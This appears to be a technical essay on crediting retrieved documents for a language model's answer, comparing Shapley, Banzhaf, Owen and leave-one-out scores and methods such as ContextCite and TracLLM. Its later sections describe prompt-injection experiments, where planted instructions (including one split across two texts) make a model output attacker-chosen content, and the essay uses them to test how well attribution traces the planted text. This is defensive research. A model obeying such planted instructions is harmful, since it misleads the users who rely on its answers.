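The proof can use unanimity games again. In a game where every set is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every document zero. A null document has the same marginal contributions in any other game as in this one, so it always gets zero. Any game can be built up one unanimity game at a time. If a document lies outside at least one of the groups T, dropping that group's game leaves the document's marginal contributions unchanged, so it keeps its score from the simpler game. Documents in every group are interchangeable,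 so they share the remainder equally. This fixes every score, and since the Shapley value meets Young's conditions, these must be the Shapley scores.

Serrano calls Young's theorem the "dual" of Shapley's. Shapley assumed additivity and derived marginal contributions, which barely appear in his axioms, while Young assumed that credit should depend on marginal contributions and derived additivity. Anyone who finds additivity arbitrary but agrees that documents should be credited for what they add therefore ends up with the same rule.

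Under strong monotonicity, a publisher who makes a document more useful can't get a lower score, but the document's share of the total can still fall, which can weaken the incentive to improve it. Suppose H's publisher improves it so that H and J together are worth 12 instead of 10, while H alone is still worth 9. The Shapley values rise from 9 to 10 for H and from 1 to 2 for J, so H's share falls from 90% to 83%. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose dividing the revenue from a single question in proportion to the scores. If that revenue stays the same, H's publisher earns less after the improvement.

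### A common mistake about additivity

Nematov and colleagues write that Shapley's axioms generally fail for retrieved documents, because the log-likelihood of an answer is not additive. They take additivity to mean that two separate groups of documents must be worth as much together as the sum of their separate values:

v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂)

Additivity in the sense of Nematov and colleagues is a property of some value functions, while Shapley's axiom restricts the scoring rule, requiring that when we add two games, the scores add too. The games can contain any amount of redundancy or synergy. In the contract example, A and B are redundant, yet the scores 3, 3 and 4 come from a rule that satisfies all four axioms. If v were additive in the sense of Nematov and colleagues, every document's score would be its value alone, and the Shapley value would be unnecessary.

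They make a similar claim about Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. They write that the linear model makes the scores satisfy additivity. The fitted model is additive in the sense of their equation, but the exact Shapley value satisfies additivity without a linear model.

The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, since the formula they use is correct. But it could mislead a platform into thinking that Shapley's guarantees disappear whenever documents overlap, when dividing credit among overlapping documents is where they are most useful. Redundancy and synergy can't break the guarantees, though approximate calculations and randomly varying values can.

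### The axioms do not determine the value function

The theorem gives a single rule for dividing v, but we still have to choose v. For example, with a new pair of documents, A and B, the original answer might have probability 0.01 with no documents or with B alone, 0.1 with A alone, and 1.0 with both.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the values are −2, −2, −1 and 0. A adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, for an average of 1.5. B adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, for an average of 0.5. On the plain probability scale, A adds 0.09 or 0.99 and B adds 0 or 0.9. A third option is to count only whether the answer is more likely than not, which is true only when both documents are present.

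| What v measures | A's score | B's score | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% and 25% |
| Probability | 0.54 | 0.45 | about 55% and 45% |
| Whether the probability exceeds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% and 50% |

The logit is infinite at a probability of 1.0, but using 0.99 instead gives a split of 63% and 37%. Each split is the Shapley value of its game, so each satisfies all four axioms. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raised the same issue for simple statistical models that produce log-odds, a probability and an accept-or-reject decision.

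The scales give different results because they weight the last step differently. With A already in the prompt, adding B raises the probability from 0.1 to 1.0, which is almost all of the total increase in probability but only half of the total increase in its logarithm. For payment, the probability scale seems better for short answers because it reflects how often readers would have seen the answer. This reason comes from the purpose of the payment, not from Shapley's axioms.

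### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Most published criticism of the Shapley value concerns its use in explaining a model's prediction by dividing it among input features such as age or blood pressure. Only some of these objections also apply to dividing an answer among documents.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that researchers have defined v in many ways that give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They show that one popular definition gives credit to features that the model never uses. It sets v(S) to the model's average output over cases that match the features in S. In their example, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In a rare case where both equal 5, knowing x is enough to infer y. The output is 22.5 above average, and x and y each get half of that. The null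 player axiom still holds for v, but it no longer means that a feature the model ignores gets zero.

Their remedy is to fix a baseline, such as a typical patient, and replace each absent feature with its baseline value. Features the model doesn't use then get zero. Document scores already work much like this, except that absent documents are deleted rather than replaced with a baseline. The calculation uses no statistical links between documents, and a document that never affects the model's output gets zero. But the broader objection still holds, as the two-document example shows. The theorem does not prove that a set of scores is "the" fair division just because it uses the Shapley value.

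Kumar and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that replace features independently. If one feature is always the product of two others, changing it alone produces an input that never occurred in the model's training data, and the model's output may be meaningless. Deleting documents mostly avoids this problem, although an empty prompt may still be unusual.

Their objection about redundancy is more serious. They show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The same happens with documents. D and E, which come from different publishers, get 5 each when both are necessary. If the retriever also returns E′, a copy of E, D adds 10 unless it joins first, so its publisher's score rises by a third, to 6.67, and E and E′ get 1.67 each.

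This result is defensible, since D is now the only document the answer can't do without. But if E and E′ belong to the same publisher, it makes little sense for that publisher's total to fall from 5 to 3.33 because of a duplicate. The practical solution is to decide what counts as one player before computing anything, for example by merging copies or by using the Owen value, which divides credit among groups first. In other games a publisher can gain from copies, so leaving them as separate players risks giving it too little or too much credit.

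Kumar and colleagues also object that the Shapley value splits credit equally when features matter only in combination. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each gets the same score, even if one is far larger than the rest. D and E likewise get 5 each, whichever contains the final answer. The equal split seems acceptable for payment, because nothing in v favors either document.

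Other objections concern what people want from an explanation. Drawing on research in philosophy and psychology, Kumar and colleagues argue that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. In one of their examples, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people cite the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary by itself. This example has the same structure as the game with D, E and E′. The Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth, so it also ranks the temperature first, as people do. Leave-one-out scores credit only the temperature, which matches people's preference exactly.

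A high score also doesn't show what would happen if an input were changed or removed. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a person's input has a positive Shapley value of 2, but the model's output is already at its maximum, so raising or lowering the input can only reduce it. In the contract example, A's score is 3, yet deleting A would leave the answer as good as before. Leave-one-out is the method for checking whether an answer would survive the withdrawal of one document. Such misreadings are apparently common. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of Shapley-based software and trusted it too much, and another that found no evidence that such software helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

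Later papers criticize Shapley scores on logical grounds. They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones regardless of the number of inputs.

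A document can change the answer's value and still score zero. G, the document with the outdated price, adds 4 when it joins first and subtracts 4 when it joins after F, so its score is zero. This cancellation seems right for dividing payment, but an engineer who took the zero to mean that G had no effect would miss the cause of the bad answer.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such results arise because the Shapley value counts sets of features that it should ignore. With documents, the model could receive any set in a prompt, but a working retriever would seldom return just one document or none. The reader's answer came from the full list, yet in a list of eight, the Shapley value gives a document's effect when it is alone in the prompt as much weight as its effect when the other seven are also there.

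## Rules that replace one of Shapley's axioms

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. Giving up one of them allows other rules, some of which suit particular purposes better.

### Without efficiency: the semivalues

Without the efficiency axiom, Shapley's other three axioms allow too many rules. For example, doubling every Shapley value would still satisfy them. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) therefore added two mild conditions to the three axioms and called the rules that satisfy them all semivalues. The first condition is that if the documents don't interact, each must get the value it has alone. The second is that if adding a document never lowers the value of any set, no score may be negative.

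Every semivalue is a weighted average of a document's marginal contributions to sets of the other documents, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. One way to get a semivalue is to include each of the other documents in the prompt independently with probability t, and take the document's expected marginal contribution to that prompt. With t = 1, the others are always present, which gives the leave-one-out score. With t = 1/2, every set of the others is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value. Drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue comes from some distribution of t, and that the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

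This also suggests a response to the complaint that the Shapley value weights nearly empty prompts as heavily as nearly full ones. If a retriever misses each relevant page one time in ten, t = 0.9 describes its prompts. In the contract example, A and B would each get 0.6, because each adds 6 only when the other is missing, and C would get 4. These scores add up to 5.2 instead of 10, so they can't divide a budget, but they are reasonable estimates of how much each document matters to that system. Dubey and colleagues similarly call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but not for measuring a player's prospects in a game.

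### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every set of the other documents the same weight:

φᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all the sets that don't contain i. This is the average value of the prompts that include document i minus the average value of those that leave it out.

The Banzhaf value gives every set of other documents equal weight, so sizes with more sets get more weight in total. With eight documents, there are 128 sets of the other seven, and 70 of them contain three or four documents. Those 70 sets get 55% of the weight in the Banzhaf value but only 25% in the Shapley value. A document's effect when it is alone in the prompt gets less than 1% of the weight in the Banzhaf value, compared with 12.5% in the Shapley value.

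In the contract example the two rules agree on 3, 3 and 4, and they agree on 5 each for D and E. They differ when three or more documents interact. If the retriever also returns E′, a copy of E, the Banzhaf values are 7.5 for D and 2.5 for each copy, which add up to 12.5 for an answer worth 10. If three documents are all necessary for an answer worth 10, each gets 2.5 and a quarter of the value is left unassigned. A platform could rescale the scores to the right total, but the scaling factor would vary from question to question, so the scores would no longer be additive.

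*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists 2-efficiency as the axiom that replaces efficiency. It requires that if two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of their separate scores. E and its copy E′ together get 5, the same as E got before the copy was added, whereas their Shapley values add up to 3.33.

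### Stability when the values are noisy

The main argument for the Banzhaf value in machine learning is that random errors in v affect it less than they affect the Shapley value. Wang and Jia (2022) tested this in *Data Banzhaf*, using training examples instead of retrieved documents. Their v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S, which varies between runs because training is partly random. They scored 20 images in repeated runs and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, but only 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, which means the last two rankings were close to random.

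To explain this, Wang and Jia define a safety margin for two players when one adds more than the other by at least a fixed amount, on average, at every set size. The margin is the smallest overall error in v that could reverse their order. Errors do the most damage in the sets with the largest weights, so no set is especially vulnerable when all the weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues.

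The Banzhaf value's margin with eight players is, by their formulas, 8 times that of leave-one-out but only about 1.8 times that of the Shapley value. The advantage over Shapley grows exponentially with the number of players, so the benefit for a short list of documents is probably smaller than the results for training data suggest. A direct calculation supports this. Suppose each of the 256 values for eight documents has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the error in a document's score is 0.13 for the Banzhaf value, 0.28 for the Shapley value and 1.41 for leave-one-out.

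Halving the error is useful when a judge grades newly written answers, but much less so when v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, because that value barely changes between runs.

A stable ranking can still be poor. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled training examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight, worse on four and equally well on one.

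### Without symmetry: weights and priority

Symmetry prevents a platform from paying an original more than an equally useful copy. Kalai and Samet (1987) drop this axiom in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, partly because a joint project may need more effort from one partner than from the other, as when a newspaper pays for an investigation and another site rewrites it.

A weighted Shapley value gives each document a positive weight λᵢ. It breaks the game into unanimity games, as before, and divides each group's amount c_T in proportion to the weights:

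φᵢ(v) = Σ c_T × λᵢ / (total weight of T), adding over the groups T that contain i

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. If D has weight 3 and E has weight 1, D gets 7.5 and E gets 2.5, instead of 5 each.

When one document copies another, the one with the larger weight gets less credit. Suppose the original, A, has weight 3 and the copy, B, has weight 1. Each starts with 6 for the renewal date, which counts it twice, so 6 must be subtracted from their combined credit. Three quarters of that comes from A's share, leaving A with 1.5 and B with 4.5. In terms of joining orders, a larger weight makes a document more likely to join late, which raises its credit if it completes the answer and lowers it if it repeats what is already in the prompt.

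Kalai and Samet describe a second family of rules that reverses the orders, so that documents with larger weights tend to join early. A then gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5, as intended, but D, which has a weight of 3, now gets only 2.5 while E gets 7.5. Kalai and Samet recommend the first family for sharing revenue and the second for sharing costs. They also prove that with three or more players, the ordinary Shapley value is the only rule in both families. So a platform can't expect one set of unequal weights to favour originals in every kind of game. The axioms also don't determine the weights, which Kalai and Samet leave to outside considerations, such as bargaining ability or the number of people a player represents.

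Order-dependent rules, such as requiring A to join before B, are the extreme form of priority. Ordering every document by publication date has the same problem as the weights. If D came out before E, D would join first and add nothing, and E would get all 10.

An original has a good claim to rank above its copy, because the copying site would have had nothing to rewrite without it. If two newspapers investigate the same story independently and publish an hour apart, the earlier one has a much weaker claim, because the later one would have supplied the fact anyway. Priority therefore seems fair only when the platform knows that one document copies another.

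Even then, the rule doesn't fully protect the original document, E. If E must join before its copy, E′, but D can join at any point, D scores 6.67, E scores 3.33 and E′ scores 0, so E loses a third of its original 5 to D. To prevent that, the rule has to treat E and E′ as a group.

### Dividing among publishers first

Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, adapted the Shapley value to games in which some players are likely to act together. For retrieved documents, the natural groups are publishers. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, describe Owen's procedure as two applications of the Shapley value:

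1. Treat each publisher as one player whose documents all enter or leave the prompt together. The Shapley value of this game is the publisher's total.
2. For each subset of a publisher's documents, repeat the first step as if the publisher had only that subset, while the other publishers keep all their documents. The results define a new game among the publisher's own documents, and its Shapley value gives their scores.

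This is equivalent to averaging over only those orders in which each publisher's documents join one straight after another.

Suppose publisher X has two pages that give a renewal date worth 6, and publisher Y has one page that gives the same date. In the first step, X and Y get 3 each. In the second step, X's two pages get 1.5 each, because X would get 3 with either page alone. The ordinary Shapley value gives every page 2, so X gets 4 and Y gets 2.

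All three pages are interchangeable, but the Owen value doesn't give them equal scores, so it breaks Shapley's symmetry axiom. Owen replaced that axiom with two narrower ones (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025, *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*). Interchangeable documents from the same publisher must get equal scores, and interchangeable publishers must get equal totals. The efficiency, additivity and null player axioms are unchanged.

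The groups don't have to be publishers. If a platform groups E with its copy E′, the group gets 5 and D gets 5, the same split as before the copy appeared. The platform can then give E priority over E′ within the group, so E gets all 5.

Grouping can also cost a publisher money. Suppose documents K, L and M are all necessary for an answer worth 12. The Shapley value gives each of them 4. If K and L have the same publisher, that publisher counts as one of two players and gets 6 instead of the 8 the two documents would earn separately. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi paradox.

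Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga examine two variants that weight each group by its size, and both give the publisher of K and L its 8. But both use the first kind of weighted Shapley value, so they penalize repetition. In the renewal-date example, publisher X would get 2 and Y 4, because X has a second page with the same date. Since retrieved pages often repeat each other, Owen's original version seems safer.

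### Without the null player axiom

Without the null player axiom, a platform can use the equal split or any mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value. In the contract example, if the platform divides a fifth of the value equally and the rest by Shapley value, A and B get 3.07 each and C gets 3.87. An irrelevant fourth document would get 0.50, giving its publisher a reason to try to get irrelevant pages retrieved.

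### The core, and a rule without additivity

Shapley's axioms leave open whether the publishers would accept the division. Game theorists study that question with the core, the set of all divisions in which no group of players receives less than it could produce alone:

Σᵢ∈S φᵢ ≥ v(S) for every set S

The scores must also add up to the value of the full list. A group S that received less than v(S) would do better on its own.

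In the contract example, the core is empty. Either A or B can produce the whole value of 10 with C, which leaves at most 0 for the other, but A can produce 6 alone. Because the documents are redundant, their separate values of 6, 6 and 4 add up to more than 10, so no division can give each document what it is worth alone.

Even when the core isn't empty, it can be harsh on duplicate documents. With D and the two copies E and E′, it contains only one division, which gives D all 10 and the copies nothing. Any share for E would leave D and E′ with less than the 10 they could produce without E, and the same reasoning rules out a share for E′.

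The core matters for payment if publishers can leave together, perhaps by licensing their pages to a rival search engine. But v(S) includes the work of the language model, so a group of publishers could obtain v(S) only if it could use another model for free. The core has little relevance to explaining an answer, because documents can't choose to leave.

The prenucleolus, a rule based on the same idea, always gives exactly one division. It makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the contract example it gives 3, 3 and 4, the same as the Shapley value, and no group is more than 3 short. When the core isn't empty, the prenucleolus lies inside it, so D gets 10 when E has a copy.

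The prenucleolus satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not additivity. Suppose one question needs document K and either L or M, another needs both L and M, and each answer is worth 10. If the questions are scored separately, K gets a total of 10, and L and M get 5 each. If they are scored as one game, any two documents are worth 10 and all three are worth 20, so each document gets 6.67.

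### Choosing which axioms to keep

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled to the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted or order-dependent Shapley value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owen value | Yes | Only within and between publishers | Yes | Yes |
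| Equal split | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prenucleolus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Efficiency and additivity are hard to give up in a payment rule, because the budget has to balance and a month's income shouldn't depend on how the platform groups the questions. The null player axiom is worth keeping too, since the platform can pay any access fee separately. Symmetry between individual documents is the axiom to relax, because the money goes to publishers rather than to documents. The Owen value, with priority for originals inside groups of copies, seems the best choice if the platform can reliably identify owners and copies.

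An engineer debugging a wrong answer doesn't need efficiency. If either of two documents is enough to cause the error, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while the Banzhaf value gives both credit. Symmetry should stay, since a document's owner and date don't affect whether it contributed to the error. The null player axiom should also stay, because a positive score for an irrelevant page would waste the engineer's time. Additivity matters less for a single answer, although it helps the engineer trace each sentence to the documents it depends on.

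An auditor can use the null player axiom and symmetry as tests, by adding an irrelevant page and checking that its score is close to zero, or by comparing the scores of two pages that have the same effect on v. Additivity lets the auditor estimate a publisher's total from a random sample of questions. The auditor needs efficiency to check payments, but not to check whether an answer depended on a particular document.

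## Scores from removing documents

All the rules so far require v(S) for every set of documents S, and finding each value takes at least one run of the model. Removal methods run the model on a limited number of prompts with some documents left out, and compute the scores from how the answer's value changes.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each document in turn and records the loss:

φᵢ = v(D) − v(D without i)

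This takes n + 1 runs of the model and works with any v, including a judge's grades.

In the contract example, A and B both give the renewal date and each score 0, while C scores 4, although there is 10 to divide. A platform that paid out these amounts would keep the other 6, and one that scaled them up to total 10 would give everything to C. Either way, the publishers of A and B would earn nothing. If one of them withdrew its page, the other's score would rise to 6.

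D and E are worth 10 together and nothing apart, so each scores 10, and the platform would owe 20 for an answer worth 10. It could halve both scores, which gives a sensible 5 each. But it would have to multiply the contract scores by 2.5, and A and B would still get nothing.

Leave-one-out shows whether removing one document would change the answer, but it is a poor measure of credit because it scores each document with all the others still present.

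Documents can be redundant without looking alike. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the example of a question about when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text states the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Either is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. They also hid a false instruction five times in each of 100 long documents, then checked the five passages with the highest scores. On the MuSiQue dataset, only 17% of the passages leave-one-out ranked highest contained the instruction.

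### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Scoring eight documents takes a manageable nine runs, but scoring each sentence of a long report can take hundreds, each over almost the whole text. *AttriBoT* combines several shortcuts to reduce this computation.

One way to speed up the scoring is to reuse earlier calculations. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If document 6 is removed, the stored results for documents 1 to 5 are still valid, and the model has to process only what comes after. In theory this saves about half the work. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, with almost identical scores.

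Another shortcut is to search in stages. With ten paragraphs, the program might remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two that mattered most, and then remove single sentences from a prompt containing only those two. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97. But if two paragraphs state the same fact, both can score near zero, and the search may discard them without scoring the sentences that contain the fact.

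Using a smaller model of the same family as a proxy saves the most computation. The large model writes the answer, and the small one only computes how probable that answer is with and without each document. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Alternatively, the small model can pick candidate documents for the large model to rescore. Because a small model stores fewer facts, it may need a document that the large model could do without, which would give that document too much credit.

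Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. They require token probabilities and, for the first shortcut, the model's stored calculations, so only someone who can run the models can use them. They also don't solve the problem of redundancy, because even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out gives A and B zero.

### Comparing whole distributions

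ARC-JSD, the method from Li and colleagues that adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the answer's tokens, also removes one sentence at a time. If P is the model's next-token distribution with the sentence and Q is the distribution without it, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the vocabulary. In one example, the model answered "A mosquito has two wings", and the divergence was largest at the word "two", as one would hope.

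This scale gives an even smaller share of the credit than the logarithm does to documents that state what the model already knows. If the Berlin and contract answers are single tokens and all the remaining probability falls on one other word, the divergences are 0.00086 and 0.565. The contract then gets about 655 times as much credit as the Berlin document, compared with 449 times on the log scale.

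Li and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring sentence was the one labeled in a dataset as containing the answer. ARC-JSD did about 10.7% better than the other methods on average. Because the labels mark which sentences support the answer, this is only indirect evidence about which sentences the answer depends on.

The ARC-JSD paper also reports speed-ups of up to three times, but its formula overstates the compute needed by ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that removes random groups of sources. The formula assumes that ContextCite reads 256 sentences in each of its 256 runs. Prompts in MuSiQue average only 94 sentences, and each run leaves out about half of them. ContextCite therefore reads about 1.4 times as many sentences as ARC-JSD with 256 runs, and about a sixth as many with 32 runs. ARC-JSD clearly needs less compute only when there are few sources, such as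 eight documents.

Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence has a very small score, reasoning that the answer came from the model's own knowledge or that the passages were irrelevant. But redundancy produces the same pattern. If two sentences each state the answer, removing either one barely changes the distribution, so the answer would be flagged even though the prompt supports it twice. Removing all the sentences at once would distinguish the two cases, but would require one more run.

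### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many sources at a time, so some of its prompts will leave out both copies of a fact. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random mask, which keeps or removes each source with probability ½.
2. Give the model the remaining sources and compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert it to the logit, y = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat this for m masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256.
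5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from the mask, and use its weights as the scores.

Write xᵢ = 1 if source i is in the prompt and xᵢ = 0 if it isn't. The linear model predicts b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where b is a constant and wᵢ is the score of source i. To choose these numbers, ContextCite uses the LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes

(1/2m) × Σ (y − b − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)² + λ × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the m masks. The last term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

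The penalty makes so few runs sufficient. In one example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica came from a prompt with 98 sentences. An ordinary regression with 98 weights and a constant has no unique solution from 32 masks, but only two sentences had much effect, and the LASSO identified them from those masks. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

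On summaries and questions from three datasets, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on gradients, attention or similarity of meaning. More masks could improve the results. The same runs can be used to score the documents for every sentence of the answer, because the program can record each sentence's probability separately and fit a new linear model to it.

ContextCite needs the probability of the answer but no access to the model's internals.

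### Why the fit gives Banzhaf values

Without the penalty, the weights that ContextCite estimates are the Banzhaf values of the game in which v(S) is the logit of the original answer's probability.

To see this, count each of the 2ⁿ masks once and replace xᵢ with zᵢ = xᵢ − ½, which changes only the constant in the fit. Now zᵢ is ½ in half of the masks and −½ in the other half, so its average is zero and its square is always ¼. For two different documents, the product zᵢzⱼ also averages zero, because all four combinations of present and absent are equally common. This means that we can find the best weight for each document separately, using the usual formula for a regression with one variable:

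wᵢ = mean of (v × zᵢ) / mean of zᵢ² = 4 × mean of (v × zᵢ)

The mean of v × zᵢ is a quarter of the difference between the average value with document i and the average value without it. Multiplying by 4 gives

wᵢ = (average v with document i) − (average v without document i)

which is the Banzhaf value.

Hammer and Holzman's *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992) proved that the best linear fit has the same average value and the same average marginal contributions as the original function. Their theorem covers functions with any real values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) describes the result as limited to games whose values are all 0 or 1, but that limit applies only to the corollary that mentions Banzhaf's name. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with the general result, as does *Explaining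 by Removing* (2020), which also gives a short alternative proof.

Hammer and Holzman also show that, in the unanimity game for a group T, the best linear fit gives each member c_T / 2^(|T| − 1). The Shapley value gives each member c_T / |T|. The two amounts are equal when T has one or two members, which is why the two rules agree on the contract example.

There the best fit has weights 3, 3 and 4 and a constant of 1.5:

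| Documents in the prompt | Value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 |
| A or B | 6 | 4.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 7.5 |
| C | 4 | 5.5 |
| C with A or B | 10 | 8.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 11.5 |

Every prediction is off by 1.5. A linear model adds the same amount for B whether or not A is there, so B's score is 3, halfway between the true effects of 6 and 0. The scores are still reasonable as averages.

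With a random sample of masks, the weights estimate the Banzhaf values and get more accurate as the sample grows. *Kernel Banzhaf* estimates these values with an unpenalized regression on sampled sets. Eight documents have only 256 possible masks, so a platform could run them all and have no sampling error.

Like other Banzhaf values, the weights don't add up to the total. Hammer and Holzman considered forcing the fit to be exact for the empty and full sets, which moves every weight by the same amount. That can give a null document a nonzero score. Suppose an irrelevant page joins D, E and the copy of E, whose Banzhaf values add up to 12.5 instead of 10. Subtracting 0.625 from each of the four documents' values corrects the total but gives the irrelevant page a score of −0.625, even though it had no effect on the answer. Kernel SHAP keeps these constraints but counts some masks more heavily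 than others in the fit, which yields the Shapley value instead.

### What the penalty changes

If we run all the masks, the penalty moves each weight toward zero by 4λ, or 0.04, and any Banzhaf value smaller than that becomes exactly zero. For an answer with a probability of one half, a shift of 0.04 on the logit scale changes the probability by about one percentage point, which hardly matters to a reader looking for the main source.

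A penalty that reduces small scores to zero could matter for payment, because the scores are no longer additive. A document worth 0.03 in each of a thousand answers should receive 30 in total, but the penalty reduces each score to zero, so a publisher whose pages help a little with many questions would earn nothing.

The penalty has a much larger effect with 32 masks and 98 sentences, because many sets of weights then fit the data almost equally well and the penalty selects one whose weights are small in total. Two interchangeable sentences can get different scores just because they appeared in different masks. Someone dividing money should therefore leave out the penalty and run enough masks that it isn't needed.

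### Repeated facts and damaged prompts

Random masks work well when two documents state the same fact, but poorly when many do. Suppose five documents state the same fact, and the logit falls by 6 only when all five are missing. Each document's Banzhaf value is 6/16, so together they get only 1.875 of the 6. These values are also hard to estimate, because only one mask in 32 removes all five documents. With 32 random masks, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five, and then the fit has no evidence that any of them matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expected their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information.

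The experiment with five hidden instructions is a good test of this. Wang and colleagues gave ContextCite 500 masks per answer, of which about 16 would remove all five copies. On MuSiQue, 72% of ContextCite's five top-scoring passages contained the instruction, compared with 17% for leave-one-out. This large improvement took far more than the usual 32 runs.

The obvious remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows how hard this can be in long visual documents, where a model can still answer correctly after the labelled source is masked because the fact appears elsewhere. One approach masked every page block that contained the fact's key words. Of the extra blocks it masked, 27.5% overlapped a known copy, compared with 60.6% for a procedure that also checked each candidate. Masking too much is also a problem, because the answer may then fail for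 lack of other information.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite is more prone to this problem than leave-one-out because it removes about half of the text each time, and models rarely read articles with half their sentences missing. The problem is much smaller when the sources are whole documents.

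The remaining weakness is the linear model. For D and E, the best fit gives each a weight of 5 and predicts 2.5 for either document alone, when the true value is 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping back a few masks and checking whether the weights predict their results. This takes little computation and seems worth doing for every answer whose scores matter. If the check fails, one could add a term for each pair of documents, as Hammer and Holzman do in their quadratic approximation. That would fit both small examples exactly, but with eight documents it requires estimating 37 numbers instead of 9. One must also still decide how to divide each pair's term between its two documents.

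### Searching very long prompts

A 20,000-word prompt cut into 100-word passages has 200 sources. The Shapley value requires averaging over random orders of these sources, which takes about 200 model runs per order. TracLLM reduces the number of runs by searching for the K most important passages, where K is chosen in advance.

With K = 5, the program repeatedly halves the text until it has more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 25 passages. It scores each group as if it were a single source and keeps the best five. It then halves each of those, scores the ten new groups, and again keeps the best five. After six rounds of scoring, five single passages are left. Each random order takes at most 58 runs instead of 200, and the prompts get shorter as the search goes on. On long stories, with 20 orders, the search cut the time per answer from more than 70 minutes to about 11 and found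 the hidden instructions about as reliably.

The search can use any scoring rule, but the choice affects how many of the responsible texts it finds. Wang and colleagues split a malicious instruction between two texts, one with the instruction to output Bob's favorite phrase and the other identifying the phrase. Scoring each text by its effect when it was the only one in the prompt found just 14% of these texts, since neither does anything by itself. TracLLM's full procedure found 95%.

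That procedure modifies the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of the marginal contributions for each group, because the importance of a document like E appears only when D is already there. It also computes scores by leave-one-out and from each text alone, then takes the highest of the three. In the contract example, this would give A 6, B 6 and C at least 4, for a total of at least 16. An investigator who wants to miss nothing may prefer such scores, but they are unsuitable for dividing money. Noisy values also raise a source's score, since random errors make the largest contributions larger.

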